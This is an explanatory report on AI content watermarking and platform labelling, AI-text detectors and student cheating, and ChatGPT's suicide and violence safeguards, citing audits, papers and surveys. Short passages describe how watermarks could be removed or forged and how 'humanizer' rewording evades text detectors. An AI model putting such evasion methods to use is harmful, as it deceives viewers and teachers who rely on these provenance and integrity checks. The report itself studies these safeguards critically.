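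A signed record holds far more information than a watermark but is far easier to lose. It is stored alongside the pixels, so a screenshot doesn't capture it. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, resizing and changes of file format as other ways to lose or break it. Mantzarlis (2025), in *The Indicator Guide to AI labels*, found that cropping an AI-generated video, or saving it to a laptop before uploading it elsewhere, removed the data that many platforms look for.

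OpenAI was already attaching signed records to images when it began adding SynthID watermarks as well in May 2026. *Finally uniform AI labeling?*, from heise online, explains that the watermark may remain after the record is lost, and that software could then use an identifier in the watermark to recover the record.

A SynthID mark or a valid record from an AI tool is strong evidence that AI made or altered a file. Finding neither proves very little, since the file may have lost them or come from a tool that adds none. For this reason, OpenAI's public checking tool gives no verdict when it finds no signal. The tool also cannot check videos, according to EBU Spotlight, a publication of the European Broadcasting Union.

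### Google's own tests

Gowal and colleagues published results for SynthID-O, the version for partner companies, not the system that marks Google's own images. They marked 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, and applied 30 kinds of edit, including filters, rotation, compression and added text. They set the threshold so that the decoder flagged 0.1% of unmarked photographs, averaged over the most severe version of each edit.

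SynthID-O's decoder found 99.98% of the watermarks after edits of random strength and 99.72% when every edit was at maximum strength. In the hardest category, severe combinations of edits, it found 98.06%. The best rival system found 90.62% at random strength and 83.37% at maximum strength. SynthID-O's watermarks were also the hardest to see. People looked for flaws in marked and unmarked pictures, giving 10,000 ratings for each system, and SynthID-O added the fewest flaws.

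These figures are much better than those of any deepfake detector on material from social media. If one image in a thousand carries the watermark and the false positive rate is 0.1%, about half of the decoder's flags would be correct, compared with about 2.3% for BitMind's video detector at the same base rate. Google could raise that share by setting a stricter threshold or letting the decoder abstain when the score is unclear.

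The comparison favors the watermark in one respect, because the decoder only has to find files that cooperating companies have marked. The developers also chose the edits and trained the system to withstand edits of this sort. The published results do not cover deliberate attacks. Someone could remove a watermark by having another AI model redraw the picture, or by training an imitation of the decoder and searching for tiny changes that fool it. An attacker might also forge the mark to make a genuine photograph look AI-generated. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks too expensive to carry out on a large scale. That would deter someone who wants to remove the watermark from a million pictures, but it may not stop a fraudster who needs only one.

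### From the generator to the viewer

A label can prevent deception only if several steps all succeed. The generator has to mark the file, and the mark has to survive saving, editing and uploading. The platform has to look for the mark and display a label. The viewer has to notice the label and change what they believe or do as a result. Google's test covers whether the mark survives editing, but none of the later steps.

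In 2025 Indicator, which investigates digital deception, tested whether five platforms were labelling AI-generated images and videos as they had promised. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing such material on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 posts, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label the output of their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled AI videos only if they were made with the tool inside its app. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and told Indicator that labelling would improve over time.

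In March 2026 Indicator repeated its audit with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the content Indicator posted, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 out of 105 (14%). Every platform except Instagram had improved since the first audit.

Whether a file was labeled depended on the tool that made it, the device used to upload it and the platform. Some files never had a signed record. Images and videos from Meta's meta.ai site, for example, appeared to carry no Content Credentials, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. Other files presumably lost their records before reaching the platform, as Mantzarlis's video did on the laptop. Platforms also account for some missing labels. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the standard's main promoters, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read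 C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally and show users nothing.

Indicator used well-known tools from companies that had promised to mark their output. People trying to deceive can avoid such tools, so the platforms probably label an even smaller share of deceptive material. However, the posts were not a sample of what users see, so a platform where most creators declare their AI content could label a larger share of its ordinary traffic than the audits suggest. The figures may also be out of date for YouTube. According to *AI Labels Everywhere*, a marketing blog post by Satish M (2026), YouTube made its labels more prominent during 2026 and began to label some undisclosed realistic AI content automatically.

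### Large totals and missing denominators

The companies prefer to publish totals. By May 2026 Google had watermarked over 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio. These figures show that watermarking is done at large scale, but nobody can work out what share of AI-generated images carries the mark without knowing how many images all tools produce. The total also doesn't measure labeling, because it includes marked images whether or not anyone labels them on platforms such as Instagram.

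Google also reported that people had used its Gemini app to check for SynthID 50 million times, or about once for every 2,000 files Google has marked. The ratio is rough because people also check unmarked files and the feature is much newer than the watermark. Still, it suggests that people voluntarily check only a tiny share of marked files, and that most viewers will learn about a watermark from a platform's label or not at all.

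Platforms also rely on people to disclose their own use of AI, and in advertising this seems to fail almost completely. Resemble AI, a company that sells detection software, scanned Facebook and Instagram ads from 509 brands and flagged about one file in 11 as containing AI media. Only two of the 3,379 flagged files carried a disclosure (Rijo 2026, *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*). Some of the flags will be wrong, roughly a tenth of them if the detector's false positive rate is 1%. But even if half were wrong, only about one AI ad file in 850 would have carried a disclosure.

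### Whether viewers notice labels and react to them

*Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms* (Kuipers, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, covers 6,039 YouTube Shorts and 6,276 TikTok videos with AI-related hashtags. On TikTok, 37% of the videos had an AI label. Creators had added nearly all of these labels, and TikTok had labelled only 1.5% of the videos. On YouTube, 52% had a label, but it was almost always in the expanded description, which viewers must open to read. Only 0.4% of the Shorts showed a label in the video player.

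Kuipers then checked 308 videos from each platform against that platform's labelling rules. Of the videos that needed a label, 67% had one on TikTok and 63% on YouTube. However, each sample was half labelled and half unlabelled, while most of the TikTok videos in the full collection had no label. Weighting the two groups by their actual shares lowers TikTok's figure to about 54% and raises YouTube's to about 65%.

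Most of TikTok's missing labels probably did little harm, because about 85% of the unlabelled videos that should have had a label were clearly unrealistic. The rest were more worrying because they included altered footage of real events and videos that used real people's likenesses. YouTube both missed labels and added unnecessary ones. About two thirds of its labels were on videos that did not need one under its rules, and nearly all of these were obviously unreal, such as videos of talking animals. Viewers who mostly see the label on such videos have little reason to take it seriously.

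Labelled and unlabelled videos received similar numbers of likes and comments per view. Sharing did not differ significantly on TikTok, and Kuipers had no sharing data for YouTube. Labelled TikTok videos had more views, with an effect size of 0.11, which was the only difference large enough to count as even a small effect by the usual convention.

Kuipers compared existing videos, so the labelled ones may have differed in quality or subject, or TikTok's recommendation system may have promoted them more. On YouTube, most viewers probably never saw the label. These results therefore don't show that labels attract viewers or that they have no effect on sharing. Engagement is also a poor guide to belief, because people may share a fake video either because it seems real or because it is an impressive fake.

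The earlier studies that Kuipers reviews had mixed results. Some found that people considered labelled content less credible and engaged with it less. Du, Zhang and Ge found more interaction with labelled content and attributed this to curiosity, while Li and Yang found no significant effect on people's intention to share. The wording and position of labels vary so much between platforms that a result from one design may not apply to another.

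Labels may also affect how people judge unlabelled content. Viewers who see warnings on some items may assume that the others have passed a check, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. That assumption is unsafe at current labelling rates. Suppose that 20% of the images in a feed are AI-generated and that the platform never labels a genuine one. If it labels 14% of the AI images, as Instagram did in the audit, an unlabelled image still has an 18% chance of being AI-generated. At the 67% rate found for LinkedIn and Pinterest, the chance is about 8%. Both figures are optimistic because real feeds also contain output from tools that add no marks.

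Even a viewer who notices a correct label learns only where the file came from. C2PA data does not distinguish a cartoon from a realistic deepfake, and a genuine photograph with a false caption gets no AI label at all. A label also does not help the subject of a sexual deepfake. In *In Transparency We Trust?*, a report for the Mozilla Foundation, Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh (2024) rated visible labels "low" and machine-readable marks "fair" for reducing the harms of undisclosed AI content. These ratings were expert judgements made before most of the evidence above existed, but little of that evidence contradicts them.

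### The case for marking files anyway

Defenders of watermarks do not usually claim that watermarks alone will stop deception. Gowal and colleagues write that SynthID alone will not solve misinformation or impersonation and must be part of a wider system that industry and governments adopt. OpenAI likewise argues for combining signed records, watermarks and public checking tools, since each can work where another fails.

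Some uses of a mark do not require the public to notice it. A journalist can check a suspicious picture before publishing it, an insurer can check the photographs in a claim, and the payload can help trace an image to the service that made it. In these cases a trained person looks for the mark and can act on it, so most of the weak steps in the chain no longer apply and Google's detection rate becomes a much better guide to usefulness. This seems to me the strongest argument for watermarks, though Google and OpenAI do not report how many frauds or false stories such checks have stopped.

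Defenders also argue that patchy labelling is temporary. Between Indicator's two audits, four of the five platforms improved, and Google added signed records more consistently. OpenAI, Kakao and ElevenLabs have adopted SynthID, and Meta plans to label authentic camera photographs on Instagram. Brendan Quinn, who heads a standards body for the news industry, told Indicator that platforms have the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" and lack only the will.

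This is plausible for companies that want to cooperate. It is much less plausible for people who want to deceive, because they can run an open image generator on their own computers and leave out the marking step. As mainstream tools become better at marking their output, these people have more reason to use other tools. A missing mark would become suspicious only if nearly all genuine files carried signatures, and the billions of existing photographs do not.

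### Marking duties in the European Union

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to put machine-readable marks on its output, whether images, video, audio or text. Those who use AI to publish deepfakes, or text on matters of public interest, must label them clearly, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The Commission confirmed that AI systems already on the market had until 2 December to meet the marking duty, so it now applies to them too.

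Companies that do not comply face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, describes exemptions for tools that only assist with editing and do not substantially change the material, and for systems that the law authorizes for detecting or preventing crime. On 2 December the Act also began to ban using AI to make intimate images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover.

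The Act requires marks to be effective, robust and compatible with one another as far as technically feasible, but the common technical standards are still being prepared. In the meantime, companies can follow a voluntary code of practice, which generally asks for several layers of marking, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the first list of signatories had more than 180 organizations.

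The marking duty should fix one of the causes that Indicator found, since Meta must now mark what meta.ai produces for users in the EU. It does much less about platforms that receive a marked file and show no label. Kuipers notes that the Act does not directly require platforms to label AI content, although a separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest ones to reduce systemic risks such as misinformation. China, by contrast, has required platforms to review and label AI-generated material since September 2025, according to Mantzarlis.

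## AI-text detectors and cheating in education

Teachers who suspect a chatbot wrote an essay seldom have a watermark to check, so they use detectors that classify the text by its wording. The first detectors wrongly flagged a lot of human writing. The best current ones almost never do, but they miss a lot of AI text that someone has edited or disguised. Students' use of AI has grown over the same period, and there is little evidence on whether detectors have slowed that growth.

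### How detectors score text

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, gives a probability to every word that could come next. The detector runs such a model over an essay, notes the probability of each word the writer actually used, and combines these into a score called perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N))

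Here N is the number of words, and each p is the probability of one word given the words before it. If every word had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Chatbots favor likely words, so their text tends to have lower perplexity than human writing. Epoch AI, a research group that tested three detectors in 2026, says GPTZero relies on perplexity and on how much perplexity varies across the text.

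Other detectors, including Pangram and Originality.ai, are classifiers trained on large collections of human and AI writing. Pangram splits a text into segments, scores each one and then labels the whole text, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025).

Short texts are difficult for both methods because a few unusual words can dominate the score. The University of Chicago Booth School of Business reports that three commercial detectors lost accuracy on passages under 50 words.

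Edited and mixed texts are difficult to classify because they may not be clearly human or AI-written. A student might write a draft and ask a chatbot to polish it, or write half an essay and generate the rest. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* describes researcher Lucky Atamhenwan's test of 81 essays. Turnitin's AI detector flagged none of the fully human essays but was less reliable on the partly AI-written ones. The results suggest that it may overstate light use of AI and understate heavy use.

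In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested AI-text detectors on 642 abstracts of academic papers, after having a Google model rewrite each one to improve its prose. Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%, respectively. Whether these flags are errors depends on a course's rules on AI editing. The instructions also asked the model to make the text sound more human, which goes beyond correcting grammar.

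The team then put the AI versions through a "humanizer", a program that rewords text to evade detection, and the two detectors flagged no more than about 4% of the results. A student who uses AI to polish original work may therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who generates a whole essay and disguises it. However, the team did not check whether the humanized abstracts still made sense.

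### The failures of 2023

OpenAI released a detector in January 2023 and withdrew it within months because of low accuracy. In the company's own tests, it caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, according to the technology site DIGIT. At those rates, even if AI had written half the essays in a class, about a quarter of the essays the detector flagged would have been written by humans.

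The best-known criticism of detectors, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. Liang (2025), in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, reports that the detectors flagged 61% of these essays as AI-written on average, and that 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. They made almost no errors on essays by American eighth-graders.

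The detectors probably flagged so many of the TOEFL essays because people with a smaller vocabulary use more predictable words, which gives their writing low perplexity. When the researchers used ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them, and when they used it to simplify the American essays, the detectors flagged more.

Critics still rely on this result. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026), an August guest post for a British think tank, opens with the 91 essays. But the result comes from detectors available in early 2023, and the leading products have improved a great deal since.

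### False positives in recent tests

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors and an open-source one. Only Pangram could keep its false positive rate at or below 0.5% without losing accuracy. The open-source tool flagged up to 78% of human text as AI-written in some genres, according to a 2025 summary of the paper by BFI, a university research institute.

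Several later tests also found very low rates. Epoch AI used 495 passages by well-known bloggers, short-story writers and scientists. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) used 200 texts from a standard research collection, and *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) used 5,000 scientific abstracts.

The most relevant test for education used real applications to a US master's program in public policy. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran detectors on essays submitted from 2020 to 2022. Applicants almost certainly wrote these essays without AI, because ChatGPT came out only one day before the last deadline.

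| Human writing | Source | Pangram false positives | GPTZero false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 495 passages by published authors | Epoch AI | 0% | 0% |
| 200 texts of several kinds | *Synthetic Sources?* | 0% | 0% |
| 306 abstracts from 2013–15 | Karr and colleagues | 0% | 0% |
| 5,000 scientific abstracts | *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* | 0.02% | not tested |
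| Admissions essays from 2020–22 | Isley and colleagues | 0–0.1% | 0.1–0.3% |

The false-positive rates of zero come from small samples, and even Epoch AI's result, from 495 passages, is consistent with a true rate of about 0.6%. But the larger samples also suggest that false positives are rare. Isley and colleagues found no sign of more false positives among international applicants or people who had taken an English test.

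These results depend on how a university treats the label "mixed", which Pangram and GPTZero can also give a text. When Isley and colleagues counted "mixed" as AI, Pangram's false positive rate per essay rose to between 1.4% and 2.8%.

False positive rates also depend on the product. In a test by the Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, some tools cleared every human text and others misclassified them all, according to The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*. Turnitin licenses its software to more than 16,000 institutions with over 71 million students, according to The Markup (2025), but independent evidence on its AI detector is limited. Even if it flags no human essays in a test of 81 texts, its true false positive rate could still be several percent.

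Nearly all these tests used writing from before ChatGPT, because researchers can be confident that a person wrote it. Today's students read a lot of AI text and may have picked up some of its habits. Pangram flagged 15% of the unedited abstracts from 2023–25 that Karr and colleagues collected, with rates of 27% in theology and 2% in chemistry. Many of the flagged authors probably did use AI. But either theologians used it far more than chemists, or the detector makes mistakes on modern theology, and nobody can tell which without knowing how the abstracts were written.

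### The text that detectors miss

Detectors catch nearly all AI text when the user makes no effort to hide it. In Epoch AI's test, each of the three detectors missed at most 1% of the passages that chatbots wrote from a simple prompt. But a student could give a chatbot a few old essays and ask it to match their style. When the test's prompts included five samples of an author's work and asked for the same style, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of passages overall and 24% to 29% of the scientific ones.

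AI-rewritten text is even harder to detect. In the test with 5,000 human abstracts, Pangram labelled between 26% and 45% of AI-rewritten abstracts as fully human, depending on the field. The rate also varied with the version of the model that did the rewriting, so an unchanged detector can become less accurate when people use a different model version.

The leading companies have evidently set their products to avoid false accusations, even if that means missing more AI text. This is the right choice if a flag can lead to a misconduct charge, but it gives students plenty of opportunity to cheat undetected.

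### False accusations at one university

If a university's students submit 100,000 honest essays a year and a detector checks them all, it flags 1,000 of them at a false positive rate of 1% and 100 at a rate of 0.1%.

A student's risk also grows with each essay. If errors were independent, an honest student who wrote 24 essays over a degree would have about a 21% chance of at least one false flag at the higher false-positive rate and 2.4% at the lower one. In practice, errors may fall repeatedly on students whose natural style resembles a chatbot's.

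Most flags could still be correct because AI-written essays are common, whereas precision is so low elsewhere because the harms are rare. If students also submit 15,000 AI-written essays and the detector catches 80% of them, it makes 12,000 correct flags. About 92% of all its flags are then correct at the higher false positive rate, and 99% at the lower one. But if all the cheats used a humanizer and the detector caught only 4% of their essays, it would make 600 correct flags and 1,000 false ones at the higher rate. As cheats get better at evading the detector, honest students make up a larger share of those it flags.

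A false flag is harmful only if someone acts on it, and some universities have. The legal site Mondaq describes *Newby v. Adelphi University*, in which a student sued after the university recorded a violation over an essay that Turnitin gave an AI score of 100%. *When the Algorithm Is Wrong* (Sever, 2026) reports that a French-born student at the Yale School of Management is also suing after being accused of using AI, and alleges discrimination against non-native speakers. The law firm Steptoe advises universities not to treat detectors as decisive and to let students challenge their reliability.

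In the *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026), one undergraduate reported avoiding certain words in case they looked like AI, and another worried constantly about being flagged despite never having used AI to write an assignment.

### Student use of AI

Stephenson and Armstrong surveyed 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates in December 2025 for the Higher Education Policy Institute, the think tank that also published Do's post. They found that 94% had used AI to prepare assessed work, up from just over half two years earlier. Much of this use is legitimate, such as asking for an explanation of a concept. The share who had put AI-generated text directly into assessed work is closer to a measure of cheating, and it rose from 3% in the 2024 survey to 8% in 2025 and 12% in 2026. Another 25% in 2026 had edited AI text before including it.

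Surveys give different estimates of how much students use AI. Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026) describes another survey, of more than 6,000 students at UK universities, in which almost a third said they did not use AI in their studies at all. Of those who did use it, 67% said they would not use it on an assessment if told not to. Students have a reason to understate forbidden use, so the trend within one survey is more informative than any single figure.

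AI writing also increased in Turnitin's data. Between April and August 2023, an average of 3.3% of English-language submissions to its detector contained at least 80% AI writing, according to Scoop's *Turnitin Data Shows Transparency About AI Use Benefits Students And Educators*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the average was 14.8%. The later figure comes from a newer version of the detector, so better detection may explain part of the rise.

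AI use also grew quickly in the master's program that Isley and colleagues studied, which banned AI but did not screen essays for it. The share of applicants with at least one essay that GPTZero identified as AI-written rose from 22% in 2023 to 45% in 2024 and 56% in 2025. The lower figures from Turnitin's customers don't show that its detector reduced AI use, because they count single submissions rather than applicants, and coursework is a very different task from an application essay.

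### Misconduct cases

The Guardian asked 155 UK universities for their misconduct figures, and 131 replied. Recorded AI cases rose from 1.6 per 1,000 students in 2022–23 to 5.1 in 2023–24, according to NDTV's *Nearly 7,000 UK University Students Caught Cheating Using AI*. Confirmed plagiarism fell from 19 per 1,000 to 15.2 in 2023–24, and early figures for the following year pointed to about 8.5, according to The Guardian's *Revealed*. Students who would once have copied may now be using chatbots instead, because plagiarism software can easily find copied passages.

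A misconduct case requires a student to cheat, a teacher to notice and report it, and a university to record it, so the number of cases depends on enforcement as well as cheating. In the 2024 survey, 3% of students, or 30 per 1,000, had put AI text directly into assessed work. That is about six times the rate of recorded cases, although not all of this use broke the rules.

Enforcement also differs between universities. Queen Mary, University of London, had 89 suspected AI cases in 2023–24 and penalized every one, while Glasgow had 130 and had imposed 78 penalties when Times Higher Education collected the figures for *Student AI cheating cases soar at UK universities*. Some other large research universities reported only a handful of cases. Differences in student honesty are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

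Teachers often do not act even when they have grounds for suspicion. *New Research*, a post on the blog The Cheat Sheet, describes an experiment in which researchers planted AI-written papers among those given to graders. The graders knew the papers were there and had been told to report them, but only 55% of the papers they flagged as AI reached the formal process. A university that persuaded its staff to report every case could nearly double its recorded misconduct without any change in cheating.

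### Universities that have switched detectors off

Washington State University cancelled Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026. The university's memo to instructors, *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software* (Davis, 2026), lists six other large US universities that have banned the detector's use in misconduct cases, including Berkeley and Michigan State. The detector had checked 148,547 pieces of work in one term, and Davis estimated that a 1% false positive rate would mean about 1,485 false flags. The estimate is slightly too high because it assumes all the work was honest.

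Davis also reported that a third of the AI cases before the university's hearing boards from 2023 to 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible", because the accusation rested on a detector alone. The share of flags that were false may differ from a third. The boards hear appeals, according to WSU's *Detecting and Reporting Misconduct Related to Generative AI*, so students who accepted the accusation never reached them. Some of the students the boards cleared may have used AI without leaving other evidence.

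Some staff objected to the cancellation. *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, a post on the university's faculty forum, points out that the rules already forbade accusations based only on a detector. Some teachers had investigated further when it flagged an essay, for example by comparing the essay with the student's earlier work.

Universities have other reasons for leaving. Arcadia University in Pennsylvania says in *Turnitin AI Writing Detection* (2026) that it did not renew its detection contract because the terms had changed. Luckhurst's *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts as Concerns Mount* (2026) reports that Newcastle and Westminster have joined Southampton in deciding not to renew with Turnitin at all. Times Higher Education's *UCL rethinks Turnitin use amid AI training concerns* (2026) reports that University College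 London is reconsidering its use of Turnitin over concerns about AI training.

In these announcements, no university compares cheating before and after it turned off its detector, or with cheating at a similar university that kept one. Recorded cases would not show whether cheating had changed, because they would probably fall without a detector even if cheating rose. A university could instead run a detector on old, anonymized essays from before and after the change, with no consequences for the students.

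### Evidence for deterrence

Supporters of detectors argue that students will cheat less if they think they might get caught. In *A brief update*, the writing teacher Mills describes telling students that Turnitin will check their major essays, that the result may be wrong, and that one purpose of the check is to discourage misuse. *Mapping Instructors' Attitudes Towards Cheating with AI* (2026) found that some teachers use detectors as a first signal before looking for other evidence. One instructor in that study tried to deter students without a detector by showing a class a document that looked blank but contained hidden text that ChatGPT could summarize.

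Another argument for detectors is that teachers would still suspect students of using AI without them, and those unaided suspicions may be wrong more often. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had classified as AI-written. The officers achieved an AUC of 0.70, far below that of a good detector. GPTZero had classified as human about a third of the essays they thought were more likely AI than human.

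In Stephenson and Armstrong's survey, 42% of students said the risk of being accused of cheating made them less likely to use AI for their studies, the most common reason given. The share was 53% a year earlier, so this fear has weakened as direct use of AI text has grown. The question also covers permitted uses, so some of these students may be avoiding help that their universities allow.

The one direct experiment is too small to settle much. Tabach (2026, *Can Humans Detect AI?*) asked 21 people to write short opinion pieces with a chatbot, and warned 12 of them that a detector would check their work. Both groups mostly pasted in the chatbot's text. On a scale where 1 means an exact copy, the warned writers averaged 0.95 and the others 0.98. But the warned writers faced no penalty, whereas a student might fail a course.

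Tabach summarizes older studies of plagiarism software, which had more encouraging results. At one medical school, plagiarism fell from 21% to 2% over successive cohorts after the school introduced software and penalties. At the University of Botswana, it fell from 20.5% to 16.2% after students were warned about Turnitin. Neither drop was measured against similar students who received no warning, and the effect of the software at the medical school cannot be separated from that of the penalties. Plagiarism software also shows the teacher the copied source, while an AI detector gives only a score, so students may fear AI detectors less.

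*Rational Ignorance in Education*, by Dee and Jacob, tested education instead. In this randomized experiment, students in half of the participating courses had to complete a short tutorial on plagiarism before submitting papers. Plagiarism fell by as much as 65%, according to Campus Technology's *Plagiarism Deterred Through Information, Not Threats* (2010). A follow-up survey suggested that the students had learned what counted as plagiarism, not that they felt more likely to get caught. A similar tutorial might help students who are unsure whether they may use AI to polish a draft, but it would probably do less about those who submit a chatbot's essay knowing that they shouldn't.

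### Changing the assessment

The alternative is to set work in which secret AI use is difficult, such as supervised or oral exams. With a supervised exam, nobody has to prove afterwards who wrote the text. Davis recommends the University of Sydney's "two-lane" approach, which separates assessments that are secure against AI from those that are not. In Stephenson and Armstrong's survey, 65% of students agreed that their assessment had changed a lot in response to AI.

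Cheating cases at many California colleges rose when teaching moved online during the pandemic, fell when students returned to classrooms, and rose again after ChatGPT appeared, according to The Markup. This is weak evidence that the setting matters. These are recorded cases, so they have the same weakness as the British ones, and teachers may have looked harder for cheating in online courses.

Secure assessment has its own drawbacks. Some students told Stephenson and Armstrong that their exams had become harder with no extra support. Morgan (2026), in *AI-proofing assessment could leave disabled students behind*, argues that many disabled students learn with the tools that universities now restrict. According to the Washington State faculty post, some programs cannot easily move away from written work or assess students in person. A detector would therefore be most useful in online courses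 that rely on essays, but students in those courses also have the most freedom to use a humanizer.

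## ChatGPT's detection of suicide risk and planned violence

When someone writes to ChatGPT about suicide or attacking other people, the response may involve several pieces of software, reviewers at OpenAI, and sometimes parents or police. OpenAI has reported large improvements in how the chatbot replies to such messages, but its reports don't show whether fewer users go on to harm themselves or others.

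In two well-documented cases, OpenAI's software flagged the user long before anyone died. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after the company's systems had flagged hundreds of his messages, according to his parents' lawsuit. In June 2025, OpenAI banned another user for breaking its rules but did not tell the police, and in February 2026 the user carried out a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. A classifier with higher recall would probably have changed little in either case, because the failures came after the users had been flagged.

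### From a message to a warning

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse to give instructions for self-harm or violence, to respond with empathy to people in distress and to direct them to a crisis line. Classifiers then check the model's replies and block those that go against this training, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025).

Other systems look for users who may be planning violence. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and software that recognizes known files. When one of them flags a conversation, a trained reviewer reads it with the surrounding messages and considers any pattern in the user's behavior. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, ban the user or send the case for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people.

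OpenAI handles suicide risk differently. In August 2025 it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because it considers conversations with ChatGPT uniquely private. Since autumn 2025 parents have been able to link their account to their teenager's, and OpenAI may notify them if its software and reviewers detect signs of acute distress. In April 2026 the company said adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact who could receive similar notices. For users with neither a linked parent nor a trusted contact, the main protection is ChatGPT's reply.

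### Tests of ChatGPT's replies

Most of the published scores concern ChatGPT's replies to users who may be at risk. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update to the default model, for which more than 170 clinicians helped define good and bad replies. OpenAI then tested the model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, using software to grade the answers. The updated model gave the desired kind of reply 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the version released in August, so failures fell by about 61%, from 23% to 9%.

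Clinicians also rated 630 replies to difficult conversations on the same subject and found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time across the subjects they rated, so there is no undisputed standard for judging these replies.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a narrower test, which checked whether replies contained anything the company's policies forbid. The share of acceptable replies rose from 87.4% to 93.3% on prompts about intent to self-harm, and from 80.5% to 89.0% on requests for self-harm instructions. Failures fell by a little under half in both categories.

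OpenAI's choice of test conversations probably exaggerates the improvement. It built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which is a sensible way to find weaknesses. But a different model of the same overall quality would fail on some different cases, so it would score better on these tests without being any safer.

The results for psychosis and mania suggest that this effect may be large. The score on the automated test rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell by 89%. OpenAI estimated that failures fell by 65% in live conversations. The clinicians found 39% fewer undesired answers, although they compared the new model with GPT-4o.

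### Estimates from live conversations

OpenAI estimates that undesired replies about suicide and self-harm also fell by 65% in actual use. Its headline range of 65% to 80% includes other subjects, and the 80% refers to conversations in which users seemed too emotionally attached to the chatbot.

The live estimate doesn't rely on hand-picked test cases, but OpenAI does not give the rate of poor replies before or after the update. A 65% reduction would leave 3.5% of relevant messages handled badly if the old rate was 10%, or 0.35% if it was 1%. The estimate also presumably covers only conversations that OpenAI's systems recognized as being about suicide, so both rates would omit poor replies to people who hinted at it too indirectly for the software to detect.

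OpenAI also estimated that about 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which is 150,000 people for every 100 million users. It estimated that about 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

These rates are so low that small measurement errors matter a great deal. Wrongly counting one harmless message in 10,000 would add 0.01 percentage points, a fifth of the 0.05% reported for messages. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. A fall to 0.04% could therefore mean that fewer users were in distress, or only that the company had changed its definition.

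| Evidence on suicide and self-harm | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test on over 1,000 hard conversations | August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5 | Desired replies rose from 77% to 91% |
| Clinicians' ratings of 630 replies | GPT-4o and October 2025 version of GPT-5 | 52% fewer undesired replies |
| Estimate from live conversations | Before and after the October 2025 update | 65% fewer undesired replies |
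| Suicides and suicide attempts among users | None | OpenAI reported no figures |

### Risk that builds up over time

People in a crisis may talk to ChatGPT for hours or return to it over several months. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might recommend a helpline when someone first mentioned suicide, but give a harmful answer many messages later. OpenAI also found that some harmful content was not blocked because a classifier had rated it as less severe than it was.

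OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes an attempt to fix the first problem. A separate model writes short notes, called safety summaries, about earlier signs of serious risk, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations. A question that seems harmless on its own might get a more cautious answer if the user had written the day before about hurting someone.

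In simulated long conversations, safe replies increased by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of possible harm to others. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, the increases were 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. OpenAI again gives no starting rates, so a 50% increase could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

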